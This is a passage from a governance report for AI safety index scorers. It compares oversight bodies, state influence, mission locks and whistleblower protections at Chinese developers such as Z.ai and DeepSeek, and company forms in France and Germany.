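Government funds usually buy ordinary minority stakes. Their investment contracts may give them rights to receive information, nominate a board member, consent to a sale or new share issue, and redeem their shares. Redemption means the company or its founders must buy the shares back if the company does not list by an agreed date. Only the information and consent rights resemble oversight, and they typically protect the investor's money. A redemption right works against oversight because a listing deadline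 gives managers a reason to release models quickly.

Such rights can end when a company lists, as they did at Z.ai. Before its listing, Z.ai raised over 8.36 billion yuan in eight rounds, with city-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai among the backers in 2025. At the end of that year, its accounts carried a liability of about 10 billion yuan for shares that investors could require it to redeem. According to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), those redemption rights ended when the company listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. A scorer who relies on an old funding announcement may therefore wrongly conclude that a state fund still holds contractual rights over Z.ai.

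### Whether political control can count as board oversight

The case for giving credit for party and state influence is that an official who can overrule a chief executive does not lose a bonus when a launch is delayed. The Chinese state has also shown that it will impose heavy losses on successful companies, as it did when it cancelled Ant Group's listing. In July 2021 the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi, a ride-hailing service, days after the company had listed in New York, and a year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan. Regulators can also hold up a release. A generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it opens to users in China. Few outside bodies in the United States or Britain could delay a launch in that way.

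Some official documents also address the dangers that safety ratings cover. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee revised in September 2025, covers loss of human control over AI and the misuse of models to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The framework is not binding, but it suggests that Chinese officials care about more than speech.

The first of three objections to giving credit is that these arrangements mostly have aims other than model safety. It is the decisive one, because an arrangement has to serve safety before a scorer applies the five tests to it. The technical standard behind the security assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, privacy and unreliable answers. A party organisation's tasks are broader still and mostly have nothing to do with model safety. Golden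 shares and party organisations in private firms have neither a written mandate on catastrophic harm nor a public record of acting on it.

The second objection is secrecy. Party committees do not publish their deliberations, and a regulator that holds back a model rarely explains why. Anthropic's trust also publishes little about what it has considered. On the scale, secrecy reduces an arrangement's credit for visibility but cannot by itself disqualify it.

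The state wants the industry to grow. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan to invest, and the State Council, China's cabinet, has set targets for spreading AI through the economy. Officials who answer for those targets, or whose city owns shares in a developer, also gain from a model release. This limits the independence score but does not reduce it to zero, because a regulator that owns no shares may care more about avoiding a scandal than about one company's growth.

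Anthropic's trust has never publicly stopped a release either, and a defender of the Chinese arrangements could object that raters still give it credit. But the trust has a written purpose that concerns AI safety, and a Chinese body could meet the same test. State-owned groups keep lists of the matters that their party committees must discuss first. If a state-controlled developer added the release of models with dangerous capabilities to its list, its committee would pass that test, and a scorer could then ask what the committee learns, who can overrule it and whether outsiders can confirm any of this.

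For now, a scorer should describe a private developer's party organisation without giving it credit for board oversight. A golden share deserves credit only in a rating that covers harmful content, and only at the subsidiary where it applies. An ordinary state stake should get no credit, just like an ordinary venture stake. The registration system is a real outside check on the harms it tests for, but it covers services offered to the public in China, so a company that posts a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download may not have to register.

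### Ethics review committees

A closer equivalent is the science and technology ethics committee required by the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in 2023. The Measures took effect that December. Universities, hospitals and companies must set up a committee if their work in life sciences, medicine or AI touches sensitive ethical areas. It needs at least seven members, with expertise in the relevant science, ethics and law, and some must come from outside the organisation. The committee reviews projects before they start, monitors them once they are under way and can suspend or end them. The organisation must register the committee on a national platform and report on its work every year.

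The measures list high-risk activities for which the authorities arrange a further review by outside experts. The list covers both political control and physical safety, since it includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems in settings where they could endanger safety or health.

These committees function more like a safety committee than a party branch does. They review relevant questions, their review is a required step, and managers cannot remove their legal basis. Their main weakness is limited independence, because the company appoints the members and a minority of outsiders may not be able to stop a project that the rest support. The measures also grew out of research ethics, where the usual question is whether a study treats its subjects decently. A committee could approve a training run on those grounds without asking whether the finished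 model would help someone write malicious software.

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology consulted on separate rules for AI. Under the draft, reviewers would consider whether a system is fair, transparent and controllable, and companies could send reviews to outside service centres. An outside centre would be more independent than an in-house committee, provided that companies could not pick the most lenient one. Scorers should use the rules in force on the date of their evidence, since any final text may differ from the draft.

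For each company, the scorer still has to find the committee itself. Useful evidence includes its members' names and employers, its registration date, its conflict-of-interest rules, and at least one anonymised case in which it delayed or changed a model.

### Z.ai

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is the easiest Chinese developer to examine because its Hong Kong listing requires it to make public disclosures. The company grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University. Its founders and their holding companies have agreed to vote together, and they held 33.03% of the shares shortly before the listing. If none of them has bought or sold shares since, the new shares issued in January and July 2026 have reduced their stake to about 29%.

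Z.ai's interim announcement lists three executive directors, three non-executives and three independent non-executives, so the independent directors cannot outvote the others on their own. The company's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* for 2025 describes four board committees, for audit, pay, nominations, and ESG and strategy. The company has used the option in the new law to give its audit committee the powers of a supervisory board. Xie Deren, an independent director, chairs that committee. Its other members are Yang Qiang, also an independent director, and Li Juanzi, who belongs to the founders' voting group. Z.ai had 981 permanent staff in June 2026 and has no supervisory board, so it should also have an employee representative among its directors, but the announcement does not identify one.

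The board is ultimately accountable for ESG matters, and the company treats "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security" as one of its 22 material topics. The three-member ESG and strategy committee studies ESG risks and makes recommendations. It also reviews strategic plans, large investments and fundraising, which gives its members reasons to want faster growth. A working group that would report regularly to the committee was still only planned when the board approved the report in March 2026. On this evidence, the committee scores 1 for information and 1 for authority.

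The ethics committee has the firmer role. Z.ai calls it the Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee, the name used in the 2023 measures, and gives it overall responsibility for ethical review and for overseeing the development of algorithms and models. The table scores it on board oversight.

| Test | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 2 | The committee reviews models before development and before a service launches |
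| Independence | Blank | Z.ai does not give the members' names or explain who appoints them |
| Authority | 2 | Its prior approval is a required step, but no published rule stops the chief executive from overruling it |
| Enforceability | 3 | National rules require ethics review, and Z.ai cannot cancel them |
| Visibility to outsiders | 2 | Z.ai publishes the committee's role but not its decisions |

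These levels apply only to the harms the committee demonstrably covers. Z.ai writes about content, privacy, fairness and transparency. It describes annotation rules for model training that align with "core socialist values", and controls on generated text that include a list of more than 500,000 sensitive terms. The account does not show the committee judging whether a model could assist a serious cyberattack or escape control. Z.ai earns credit for the first group of harms, but should receive credit for catastrophic risk only once it confirms that assessments of that risk go to the committee.

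The question is pressing because Z.ai reports strong cyber capabilities. By its own account, its model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of cyber capability, above two leading American systems. Working with security teams, it had found 2,436 software flaws by the end of June 2026, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Z.ai limits its most sensitive cyber capabilities to verified researchers. For models whose weights it publishes, it relies on testing before release. Refusing to release a model can work only at that stage, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

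A scorer should give Z.ai 1 on authority until it publishes terms that bind it to the results of outside evaluations. Z.ai writes in its interim announcement that the balance between releasing a capability and reducing its risk is "judged by external parties, not by the Company itself". Taken literally, this would mean that outsiders can stop a release, which would score 3. But Z.ai only invited professional teams to assess dangerous capabilities, which leaves the decision with the company. It does not name the teams, publish their findings or describe a case in which they opposed a release.

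Z.ai also cites its reports to national vulnerability databases as outside confirmation. A database can confirm that a flaw is real, but not that the model that found it is safe to release. One of these databases, CNNVD, is run by a centre with links to the Ministry of State Security, so the reports also give an intelligence agency knowledge of software flaws. This falls outside the oversight item, but a scorer should record it beside the score.

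The same announcement describes Z.ai's ambition of "Fully Self Training", in which each generation of models builds the environments that train the next. Many engineers still take part in that loop, and Z.ai promises that people will keep making the final judgements about risk. It does not say which people, or which committee would decide that humans had too small a part in the loop. A named body with the power to pause the work would raise Z.ai's score more than further general assurances would.

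The governance chapter of the ESG report covers the board and its committees and mentions no party body. Z.ai published its articles in Chinese under its registered name, 智譜華章 (2026). Article 1 lists the interests of the company, its shareholders, employees and creditors but does not cite the party's constitution, whereas ZCZL's first article does. This omission suggests that Z.ai has not adopted the stronger wording. However, Z.ai's Article 1 also names the regulator's model articles among its sources, and a later article of that model contains the one-sentence party clause. A scorer should therefore expect to find the same sentence in Z.ai's text and should give it little weight.

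State ownership of Zhipu may change soon. In July 2026 the company sold 19.78 million new shares for about HK$31.4 billion to at least six professional investors, whom it described as independent but did not name. It also plans to list in Shanghai, according to Wu and Singh's *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*. The agenda for its June shareholder meeting included the plan, with up to 38.8 million new shares and a fundraising target of 15 billion yuan, according to Webull's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Atlas announces annual general meeting* (2026). State funds could have bought shares in July or could buy them in the Shanghai listing. An ordinary holding would not change the oversight score, but a new right to appoint a director or veto a decision might. The Shanghai prospectus is the place to check for such a right.

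### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, publishes much less. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and financed it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Chinese company records in early 2025 showed him controlling about 84% of it.

| | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Joint-stock company listed in Hong Kong | Limited company with no listing |
| Largest voting bloc | Founders who vote together, about 29% | Liang Wenfeng, about 84% in early 2025 |
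| Who can amend the articles | Two-thirds of votes at a meeting, so the founders need allies | Liang alone, on the 2025 figures |
| Independent directors | Three of nine | None required by law |
| Regular disclosure | Results, ESG reports, shareholder resolutions | Basic entries in the company register |

Chinese law allows a limited company that is small or has few shareholders to have a single director instead of a board, and to have no supervisors if all the shareholders agree. A scorer should therefore check the company register for DeepSeek's directors before asking about board committees. If Liang can appoint and remove everyone who approves a release, independence scores 0 or 1, largely regardless of their titles.

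As with Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Liang's control shields the company from impatient investors without restraining Liang himself.

The Information reported in March 2025 that provincial authorities in Zhejiang had begun screening potential investors in DeepSeek before they could meet the company's leaders. If that is accurate, officials had a say over DeepSeek's ownership without holding ordinary or golden shares. The screening was apparently meant to protect a national asset, so it earns no points as safety oversight. But a scorer should not describe DeepSeek as "independent of the state" simply because no government body appears among its shareholders.

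Ownership may have changed since 2025. The current register will list any state fund that has become a direct shareholder, but not the rights its contract gives it. A report of investment talks is weaker evidence than a register entry, which is weaker than a contract or amended articles of association.

The ethics measures also apply to unlisted companies such as DeepSeek. If its work falls in a sensitive area, DeepSeek must have an ethics committee and register it. A rater can ask for the registration date and the list of members, neither of which would reveal a trade secret. A refusal would be more informative than the absence of an annual report.

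### Whether either company has a mission lock

China has no counterpart to the public benefit corporation, but a company could create a mission lock in its articles.

Z.ai's stated purpose does not concern safety. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under its former English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, describes "enabling machines to think like humans" as the company's sole objective. It also gives a formula in which the commercial value of artificial general intelligence equals the upper limit of a model's intelligence multiplied by the volume of use. A company faithful to these aims would build stronger models and sell more of them, so locking in the aims would not make it more cautious.

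Z.ai's safety commitments are in its ESG report and interim announcement, both of which managers can rewrite without a shareholder vote. The ESG report sets "red lines" against using the company's technology for lethal autonomous weapons or for surveillance that infringes privacy. The interim announcement promises that outside confirmation of risk judgements will strengthen as the company's models improve. No outsider clearly has the job of enforcing these commitments. In January 2025 the United States put the company on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, which the company disputed, but no independent body is charged with deciding whether its conduct was consistent with the red lines.

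The founders could use their votes to protect a safety clause if Z.ai adopted one. Amending the articles takes two-thirds of the votes at a meeting, so their bloc, with 29% of all shares, can defeat a change whenever turnout is below about 86%. After the largest planned share issue in Shanghai, the bloc would hold about 26% and could defeat a change if turnout were below 79%. At present these votes protect the founders' position. A mission lock would need a clause that binds the founders too, such as a requirement that independent directors approve any weakening of the company's release rules.

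Judging by 2025 ownership figures, DeepSeek has no mission lock, because Liang alone could amend the articles. Its commitment to open research depends on him, and open weights are in any case a doubtful proxy for safety. Yet DeepSeek could build a stronger lock than Z.ai. The Company Law allows a limited company's articles to allocate votes differently from capital contributions, so Liang could give an independent foundation a veto over changes to a few named safety clauses. Z.ai has less freedom because a joint-stock company that has already offered shares to the public cannot issue new shares with extra votes.

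Z.ai's shareholders can also put proposals to its general meeting. The 2023 revision of China's Company Law lowered the holding needed to do this in a joint-stock company from 3% to 1%. At July's placing price, 1% of Z.ai was worth about HK$7.4 billion, so this route mainly suits large investors, including the state funds that backed the company before it listed. If one of those funds proposed a safety clause and voted for it, scorers would have their first public evidence of a state investor using its shares to promote safety.

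## Reporting channels and protection for employees in China

Shareholders can defend a safety clause only if they find out that the company has broken it, and employees usually find out first. In a one-sentence note on Chinese law for AI Safety Index reviewers, the Future of Life Institute writes that "China does not have a regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers" and adds that this is especially true of AI safety.

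Several Chinese statutes forbid employers to dismiss workers who report them, and regulators pay rewards to insiders. However, these laws protect reports about particular industries or kinds of violation, and a dangerous AI model seldom fits any of them. A scorer who assumed that China has no whistleblower protection would therefore be nearly right about AI safety, but would miss the few situations in which the laws do apply.

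### Rewards and protection for insiders

In September 2019 the State Council issued guidance on how officials should supervise businesses. Point 16 calls for a system of "whistleblowers" and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major hidden risks. Conventus Law (2019) called this China's first attempt to set up such a system at State Council level, although earlier rules, mainly on food and drugs, had used the term "whistleblower". The mention of hidden risks is promising for AI engineers, whose concerns may be about something lawful. But according to Clifford Chance's *Whistleblowing in China* (2022), the guidance is an instruction to ministries and provincial governments, so a dismissed worker cannot sue under it.

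Ministries have since written rules for their own fields. Xinhua's *China encourages whistleblowing to improve market regulation* (2019) reports that an official at the market regulator promised more encouragement and protection for company insiders. In 2021 the regulator and the Ministry of Finance introduced rewards of up to 1 million yuan, then about $157,000, according to DLA Piper's *Raising the Bar on Blowing the Whistle*. Zhong Lun's *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors* explains that to receive one, the reporter must identify the offender and supply key evidence, the regulator must not already know the facts, and the case must end in a penalty. The reward therefore comes too late to support someone who loses their job before the case ends.

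Protection against dismissal comes from laws on particular subjects. The Food Safety Law and the Drug Administration Law forbid companies from ending or changing the contract of an employee who reports them. The Work Safety Law forbids employers from cutting a worker's pay or benefits, or ending the contract, for criticising or reporting safety problems or refusing a dangerous order.

| Rules | Who may report, and to whom | Subjects | If the employer retaliates |
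|---|---|---|---|
| Market regulation measures, 2021 | Any individual except the regulators' own staff, to market regulators | Serious violations involving product safety, systemic risk, danger to people or property, or suspected crime | No employment remedy |
| Food and drug laws | Anyone, to the food or drug regulator | Breaches of those laws | The company may not end or change the contract |
| Drug and device notice, 2025 | Current staff, staff who left within a year, vendors and temporary contractors, under their own names, to the drug regulator | Quality and safety of drugs and medical devices | Drug staff can rely on the drug law |
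| Work Safety Law | Workers, to the employer or the safety authorities | Hazards and violations in the employer's operations | The employer may not cut pay or end the contract |
| Securities rules | Anyone, to the securities regulator | Fraud and other market violations | The regulator keeps the identity confidential |
| Duty-crime provisions, 2016 | Anyone, to prosecutors | Corruption and abuse of office by officials | Prosecutors must protect the reporter, and unlawful dismissal counts as retaliation |
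| Cybersecurity Law | Anyone, to the internet, telecoms or police authorities | Conduct that endangers networks | The authorities keep the identity confidential |
| Interim Measures for generative AI, 2023 | Users, to the authorities | Services that break the law | No employment remedy |

Some of these schemes reward only people who give their names. Prosecutors normally pay named reporters of official corruption up to 200,000 yuan, or more with higher-level approval, according to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* (2026). The Ministry of Ecology and Environment (2020) encourages company insiders to report pollution and also directs rewards to named reporters. In September 2025 the securities regulator proposed paying anonymous reporters too, up to 1 million yuan, if they reveal their identity when officials ask.

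Criminal law adds little protection for engineers at private AI developers. Article 254 of the Criminal Law punishes state officials who abuse their power to retaliate against complainants or informants, with up to two years in prison in ordinary cases and seven in serious ones, but it does not cover managers at private companies. Article 255 does cover company leaders, but it protects only accountants and statisticians who resist breaches of accounting or statistics law. It would therefore protect an accountant who refuses to falsify Alibaba's revenue, but not an engineer who refuses to falsify a safety test.

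### What an engineer worried about a model can use

An engineer might find that an unreleased model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and that managers intend to publish its weights anyway. The Work Safety Law fits this case poorly because it covers accidents in the employer's own operations, and the harm would happen elsewhere. The market regulator's categories look broader, and DLA Piper (2022) lists among them violations that create systemic risk or seriously endanger people's safety. But the engineer would still have to identify a violation, and publishing the weights may not be one.

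The engineer has better options if the company has broken a specific legal duty. The internet regulator would handle a falsified security assessment, which a public chatbot needs, and the market regulator would handle advertising that claims a model passed tests it failed. If the company has shares on a mainland exchange and misled investors about the danger, the engineer could report it to the securities regulator. These regulators would not address the danger itself, but each can demand documents and impose a penalty.

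China's newer rules on technology have not closed this gap. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, include an article on AI that commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring but creates no right for employees. Measures in force since November 2025 oblige network operators to report serious cyber incidents quickly, but this duty falls on the company and does not change the position of an engineer who disagrees with its account.

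British law has a similar weakness but a stronger remedy, because the usual cap on compensation does not apply when an employer dismisses someone for a protected report. A Chinese engineer whose report falls outside the special statutes has to rely on the Labour Contract Law, which treats the case as an ordinary dismissal.

A dismissed engineer can go to a labour arbitration commission and then to court, where the employer has to prove a lawful ground for the dismissal. If it cannot, the engineer can ask for the job back or for twice the normal severance. Normal severance is one month's pay for each year of service, but for high earners the monthly figure is capped at three times the local average wage. If that average were 12,000 yuan, an engineer earning 80,000 yuan a month with three years' service would receive 36,000 × 3 × 2 = 216,000 yuan. That is less than three months' pay, a small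 amount for a company that wants to remove a critic.

A whistleblower's report can be effective where the law sets a clear standard. In July 2018 a veteran worker's tip-off led the drug regulator to inspect Changchun Changsheng, one of China's largest vaccine makers. Inspectors found that the company had fabricated production records for 110,000 doses of rabies vaccine, according to Caixin Global's *China Mulls Whistleblower System for Food and Drug Safety* (2019). Police later arrested executives. The inspectors knew what accurate records should look like and had the power to enter the factory. An official warned about an AI model's biological capabilities would have no comparable legal standard to check the warning against.

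### What a reporter risks

A Chinese worker who takes a concern beyond the authorities faces much greater risks. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, giving state secrets or intelligence to someone abroad usually carries five to ten years in prison and can carry a life sentence. It is hard for an employee to judge what counts as a state secret. Z.ai, for example, sells its models to public bodies, and an engineer working on a public contract might not know which test results an official would consider secret.

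Chinese trade-secret law can cover almost any internal safety evaluation. Serious infringement is punishable by up to ten years in prison, and since 2021 supplying trade secrets to foreign organisations has been a separate crime. American law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Draft rules that China's market regulator published in 2020 would have let staff disclose trade secrets when necessary to protect public safety or expose a crime. Scorers should check whether the rules in force on their evidence date include such an exemption.

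Rules from 2021 also forbid cybersecurity researchers to give details of an unpublished software flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If an engineer at Z.ai feared that the company's model was finding flaws faster than anyone could repair them, the engineer could not lawfully send unpublished examples to a foreign safety institute as evidence.

An engineer who speaks publicly risks a defamation case. Courts can treat online defamation as a crime when the author has invented the facts and the post receives at least 5,000 views or 500 reposts. An engineer with sound evidence should have a defence, but may have to disclose confidential material to establish it. Only licensed organisations may publish news online, and foreign nonprofits must register or file their activities with the authorities to operate in mainland China. Engineers in China therefore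 lack the independent journalists and whistleblower charities that colleagues in California or London can consult.

On 30 December 2019, less than four months after the State Council's guidance, a Wuhan doctor named Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat group about patients with an illness resembling SARS. Police had him sign a reprimand for spreading untrue statements. He died of Covid-19 in February 2020, and the police withdrew the reprimand the next month, after an investigation from Beijing. Unlike the vaccine worker, who had gone to a regulator, Li had warned his peers. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the law, which encourages people to inform officials and offers little to those who warn anyone else.

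Not all Western policies are better than Chinese ones at protecting staff who go to the media after other channels fail or when there is an urgent danger to the public. On the institute's sub-item for this protection, Google scored 10 out of 10 and OpenAI 5, but every other company, including Anthropic, scored zero.

### The Alibaba case of 2021

The index's entries on Chinese developers include only one retaliation case, which did not involve AI. In August 2021 an Alibaba employee wrote in a post that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her and that the company had ignored her internal complaints. The post spread across Alibaba's intranet and Chinese social media. Alibaba dismissed the manager, and Daniel Zhang, then its chief executive, called the incident shameful and promised zero tolerance of harassment. Ten other employees who had publicised the case also lost their jobs.

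In November Alibaba dismissed the woman herself, accusing her of spreading false information and damaging the company's reputation. A vice-president who had resigned over the scandal then sued her for defamation, denying that he had ignored her complaint. Prosecutors decided that the manager's conduct was not a crime, but in June 2022 a court in Jinan upheld at least part of her accusation, sentencing the client to 18 months in prison for forcible indecency.

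The case is good evidence that in 2021 Alibaba would punish staff who took a complaint outside its own channels, even when the complaint had substance and the chief executive had publicly apologised. An engineer who posted a warning about a Qwen model could expect the company to make the same two accusations, and would have weaker legal ground than the employee in this case. The Civil Code, which took effect in January 2021, requires employers to prevent sexual harassment, including by investigating complaints. Alibaba has no equally clear duty to investigate a concern about a model.

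The Alibaba case is weak evidence of how the company treats a safety report made quietly to its compliance staff. The complaint was about colleagues, the dispute became a national scandal, and the managers involved worked in another part of the group. It also happened nearly five years before the index's evidence cutoff, well outside the 24 months that the institute suggests weighting double. A scorer should count the case against Alibaba Group's record on retaliation, at the lower weight, but not treat it as a finding about the Qwen team. The absence of any similar case at DeepSeek or Z.ai is even harder to interpret, given the limits on Chinese journalists and the legal risks of speaking to them.

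### Hong Kong's comply-or-explain rule

The index doesn't mention a Hong Kong stock exchange rule on whistleblowing that applies to Chinese developers listed there. Provision D.2.6 of the exchange's Corporate Governance Code calls for a whistleblowing policy and system that let employees, customers and suppliers raise concerns, in confidence and anonymously, with the audit committee or another committee that has a majority of independent directors. The code is comply-or-explain, so a listed company must follow each provision or publish its reason for not doing so. The whistleblowing provision was only a recommendation until the exchange made it a code provision in 2022.

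The provision is useful on paper. It covers possible improprieties "in any matter" related to the company, which is broad enough for an engineer to argue that a reckless release qualifies, and it sends reports to people who don't run the business. But it offers no remedy for retaliation, and a company can comply by explaining why it has no whistleblowing policy.

Item B7.2 of a separate ESG reporting code calls for companies to describe their whistle-blowing procedures and how they implement and monitor them. Because the item is listed under anti-corruption, a company can answer it fully by describing a bribery hotline.

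Z.ai listed on 8 January 2026, so the governance code did not yet apply to it in the year its 2025 results cover. Its first annual statement on D.2.6 for a period under the code will come in its 2026 annual report, due by the end of April 2027. DeepSeek is not listed, so it does not have to make this statement. Since 2009, mainland China's Basic Rules for Enterprise Internal Control have required listed companies to run a reporting hotline and protect the people who use it, according to Zhong Lun. Other large companies are only encouraged to do so. Z.ai will also come under these rules if it completes its planned Shanghai listing.

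### The reporting policies of Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax

The institute found no public whistleblower policy at Z.ai, scored it zero on all 29 sub-items, and wrote in its recommendations that the company had no clear whistleblowing channel. Z.ai's board approved the *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* on 27 March 2026, and the company published it in April, before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

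In the section on bribery and corruption, Z.ai writes that it has formed a Sunshine Management Committee of senior managers, with "a dedicated email as an independent reporting channel". The company promises "anonymous reporting and protection against retaliation". A special fund pays cash to whistleblowers who give their real names and provide key evidence that the company verifies. The board's audit committee supervises the anti-corruption work, which the Internal Control and Audit Department coordinates. Directors receive anti-corruption training, and new employees learn about business ethics during induction.

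The document also says staff can put anonymous notes in suggestion boxes in the restrooms on each floor, join an online group to propose improvements, or arrange to speak to a "Chief Service Officer", which Z.ai describes as a direct route to senior management. Its examples of issues to raise are workflow and the office environment. The ethics committee also sets up complaint and reporting channels when a service launches, though these seem to be for users.

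The institute's finding that Z.ai has no public policy is defensible, because the company describes a reporting channel but does not publish the policy. Z.ai gives no scope, deadlines, appeals procedure or figures on reports received. The claim that it has no clear channel is mistaken. On the institute's transparency scale, Z.ai belongs in the tier for fragments of a policy, and there is at least some evidence for the sub-items on confidentiality and retaliation.

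The channel still scores low on catastrophic risk. Z.ai presents it as an anti-corruption tool and does not indicate that the committee would accept a report about a model's capabilities. The channel's independence is also doubtful. Z.ai counted only four senior managers at the end of 2025, so an engineer who objected to a release would probably be writing to some of the people who had approved it. Z.ai also does not say whether former staff, including the 445 people who left in 2025, can use the channel or rely on its protection.

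The index's evidence on Alibaba is the company's 2014 code of ethics. Under the code, employees report to a Compliance Officer, Alibaba promises not to retaliate, and there are further whistleblower procedures that the company may update. The institute gave Alibaba 2 out of 10 for multiple reporting channels and 2 out of 10 for an impartial recipient, yet it says in its recommendations, in the same words it used for Z.ai, that there is no clear whistleblowing channel.

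A scorer can establish more from Alibaba's listings. US securities rules require the audit committee of a company listed in New York to have procedures for confidential, anonymous employee complaints about accounting and auditing. Alibaba must also disclose in its annual Form 20-F whether it has a code of ethics for its top executives, so a scorer can check the filing and its exhibits for a newer version of the 2014 document. Alibaba has also had a primary listing in Hong Kong since August 2024, so the whistleblowing provision in Hong Kong's governance code should apply to it. The privacy channel that Ranking Digital Rights found in 2025 is further evidence that the 2014 document is out of date.

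American law gives Alibaba's staff in China a way to report misconduct but little remedy if the company retaliates. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court heard the claim of a compliance officer at Siemens's Chinese subsidiary who alleged that the company had dismissed him for reporting bribery. Siemens had shares listed in New York at the time, but the court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation did not apply to events outside the United States. A Qwen engineer in Hangzhou would face the same obstacle, even after reporting an accounting problem through a channel that American law provides.

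MiniMax, a Shanghai developer outside the index, listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, a day after Z.ai, and is subject to the same two codes. A scorer should look for its answer to B7.2 in its ESG report and its statement on D.2.6 in its governance report, then check who receives reports, whether they can cover safety, and whether former staff are protected. From the listing alone, a scorer can conclude only that MiniMax must address these questions in public.

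### Which channels can count as equivalents

No single arrangement in China gives an engineer worried about catastrophic risk both access to someone who can act on the concern and a remedy for retaliation, so a scorer has to score access and remedy separately.

| Channel | Access to someone who can act | Remedy after retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the internet, market or securities regulator | Yes, if the company has broken a rule that the regulator enforces | No |
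| Food, drug and work-safety laws | Yes, within their subjects | Yes, within their subjects |
| Labour arbitration and the courts | No | Partial, for any employee, with low compensation for high earners |
| Audit committee channel under Hong Kong's code | Yes, once the company confirms that it complies and that model safety is within scope | No |
| Z.ai's Sunshine Management Committee | For corruption only, on present evidence | A promise by the company, which no outsider enforces |

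According to CMS, the agency that supervises a state-owned developer such as China Telecom can order it to set up a whistleblower system if it has none. The scorer would still have to check whether the system accepts reports about AI models.

Scorers should give every Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, a small amount of credit for labour arbitration, because it puts disputes before someone the company does not employ. They should give the same kind of credit for ordinary employment tribunals elsewhere. Companies can easily raise their scores above that minimum. If Z.ai published a rule that reports about dangerous models go to the independent members of its audit committee, its staff would have a better recipient for those reports than Meta's staff would have under Meta's planned protocol.

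## European startups: company forms, employee representation and whistleblower law

An engineer in Paris has stronger legal protection for reporting a dangerous model than one in Hangzhou. European Union law requires most employers to run a reporting channel and gives staff a remedy against retaliation, and since August 2026 that protection has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Yet Mistral, the only company in the AI Safety Index with its headquarters in the EU, received an F for governance and the lowest overall score, 0.33. Much of that result comes from how little Mistral publishes. Some of it may come from items about governance bodies that a young French company doesn't need to have.

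### Companies that need no board

Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), or simplified joint-stock company, registered in Paris under number 952 418 325, according to *Mistral AI*, an entry in the online directory Europe Alternatives. French startups often choose this form because the law lets the company's statutes (its founding rules) determine most of its organisation. The Commercial Code requires only one organ, a president who represents the company to outsiders. The statutes determine who appoints and dismisses the president, whether there is a board, what it may decide, and what majority shareholders need for most decisions. Shareholders must always decide a few matters together, such as mergers and the annual accounts.

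Mistral Compute 9, a Mistral subsidiary that deals in computing infrastructure, shows how little an SAS needs. It has one shareholder and one euro of capital. Its first entry in the official gazette, BODACC's *Annonce n° 1957* (2026), lists only one officer, its president Arthur Mensch, who is also Mistral's chief executive. Mistral Compute Holding then replaced him as president, according to BODACC's *Annonce n° 1613* (2026). A scorer looking for the subsidiary's directors would find none, which is lawful for an SAS.

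An SAS cannot list its shares on a regulated stock market. To do so, it would normally become a *société anonyme* (SA), which must have either a single board or a management board under a supervisory board. A startup formed as an SAS may therefore have no conventional board until it prepares to go public.

Germany's usual form for a private company is the GmbH, a limited liability company run by one or more managing directors. Shareholders appoint the managing directors, can ordinarily dismiss them at any time, and can give them binding instructions, whereas an American board could refuse such instructions. A GmbH needs a supervisory board only when it has more than 500 employees. A smaller one may set up an advisory board, whose powers depend entirely on its articles of association.

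In both forms, the owners can stop a release without going through a board. This authority is real, but it does not make oversight more independent, because the owners gain from the release. The flexibility of these forms also lets a company set up strong oversight easily. For example, an SAS whose statutes gave an outside safety panel a veto over releases would score higher on board oversight than a listed company whose audit committee had never discussed a model.

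The scorer should therefore read a company's articles of association before deciding that it lacks a governance body. France's industrial property office, INPI, publishes them online, and the German commercial register provides articles and shareholder lists for free. Shareholders' agreements, which often contain the investors' vetoes, usually stay private in both countries.

### The société à mission

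The nearest French relative of the public benefit corporation is the *société à mission*, a status that a 2019 law opened to commercial companies of any form, including the SAS. A company qualifies in four steps:

1. It writes a purpose into its statutes, together with the social and environmental objectives that it will pursue.
2. It creates a mission committee, separate from its other organs, with at least one employee as a member. The committee can demand the documents it needs and reports to shareholders every year. A company with fewer than 50 employees can appoint a single mission officer instead.
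3. It declares the status to the commercial court registry.
4. It hires an accredited outside verifier, who checks at least every two years whether it is meeting the objectives. The company must publish the verifier's opinion on its website.

If the verifier's opinion is negative, prosecutors or anyone with an interest can ask a court to make the company stop using the title.

Delaware requires neither a committee nor an outside verifier, so the French status is better at revealing neglect. It is still a fairly weak mission lock. On the five tests, a committee whose mission covered AI safety would score 1 for information, because nobody has to warn it before a change of purpose, 2 for independence and 1 for authority. It would score 2 for enforceability, because shareholders can rewrite the mission, and 3 for visibility, for an average of 1.8.

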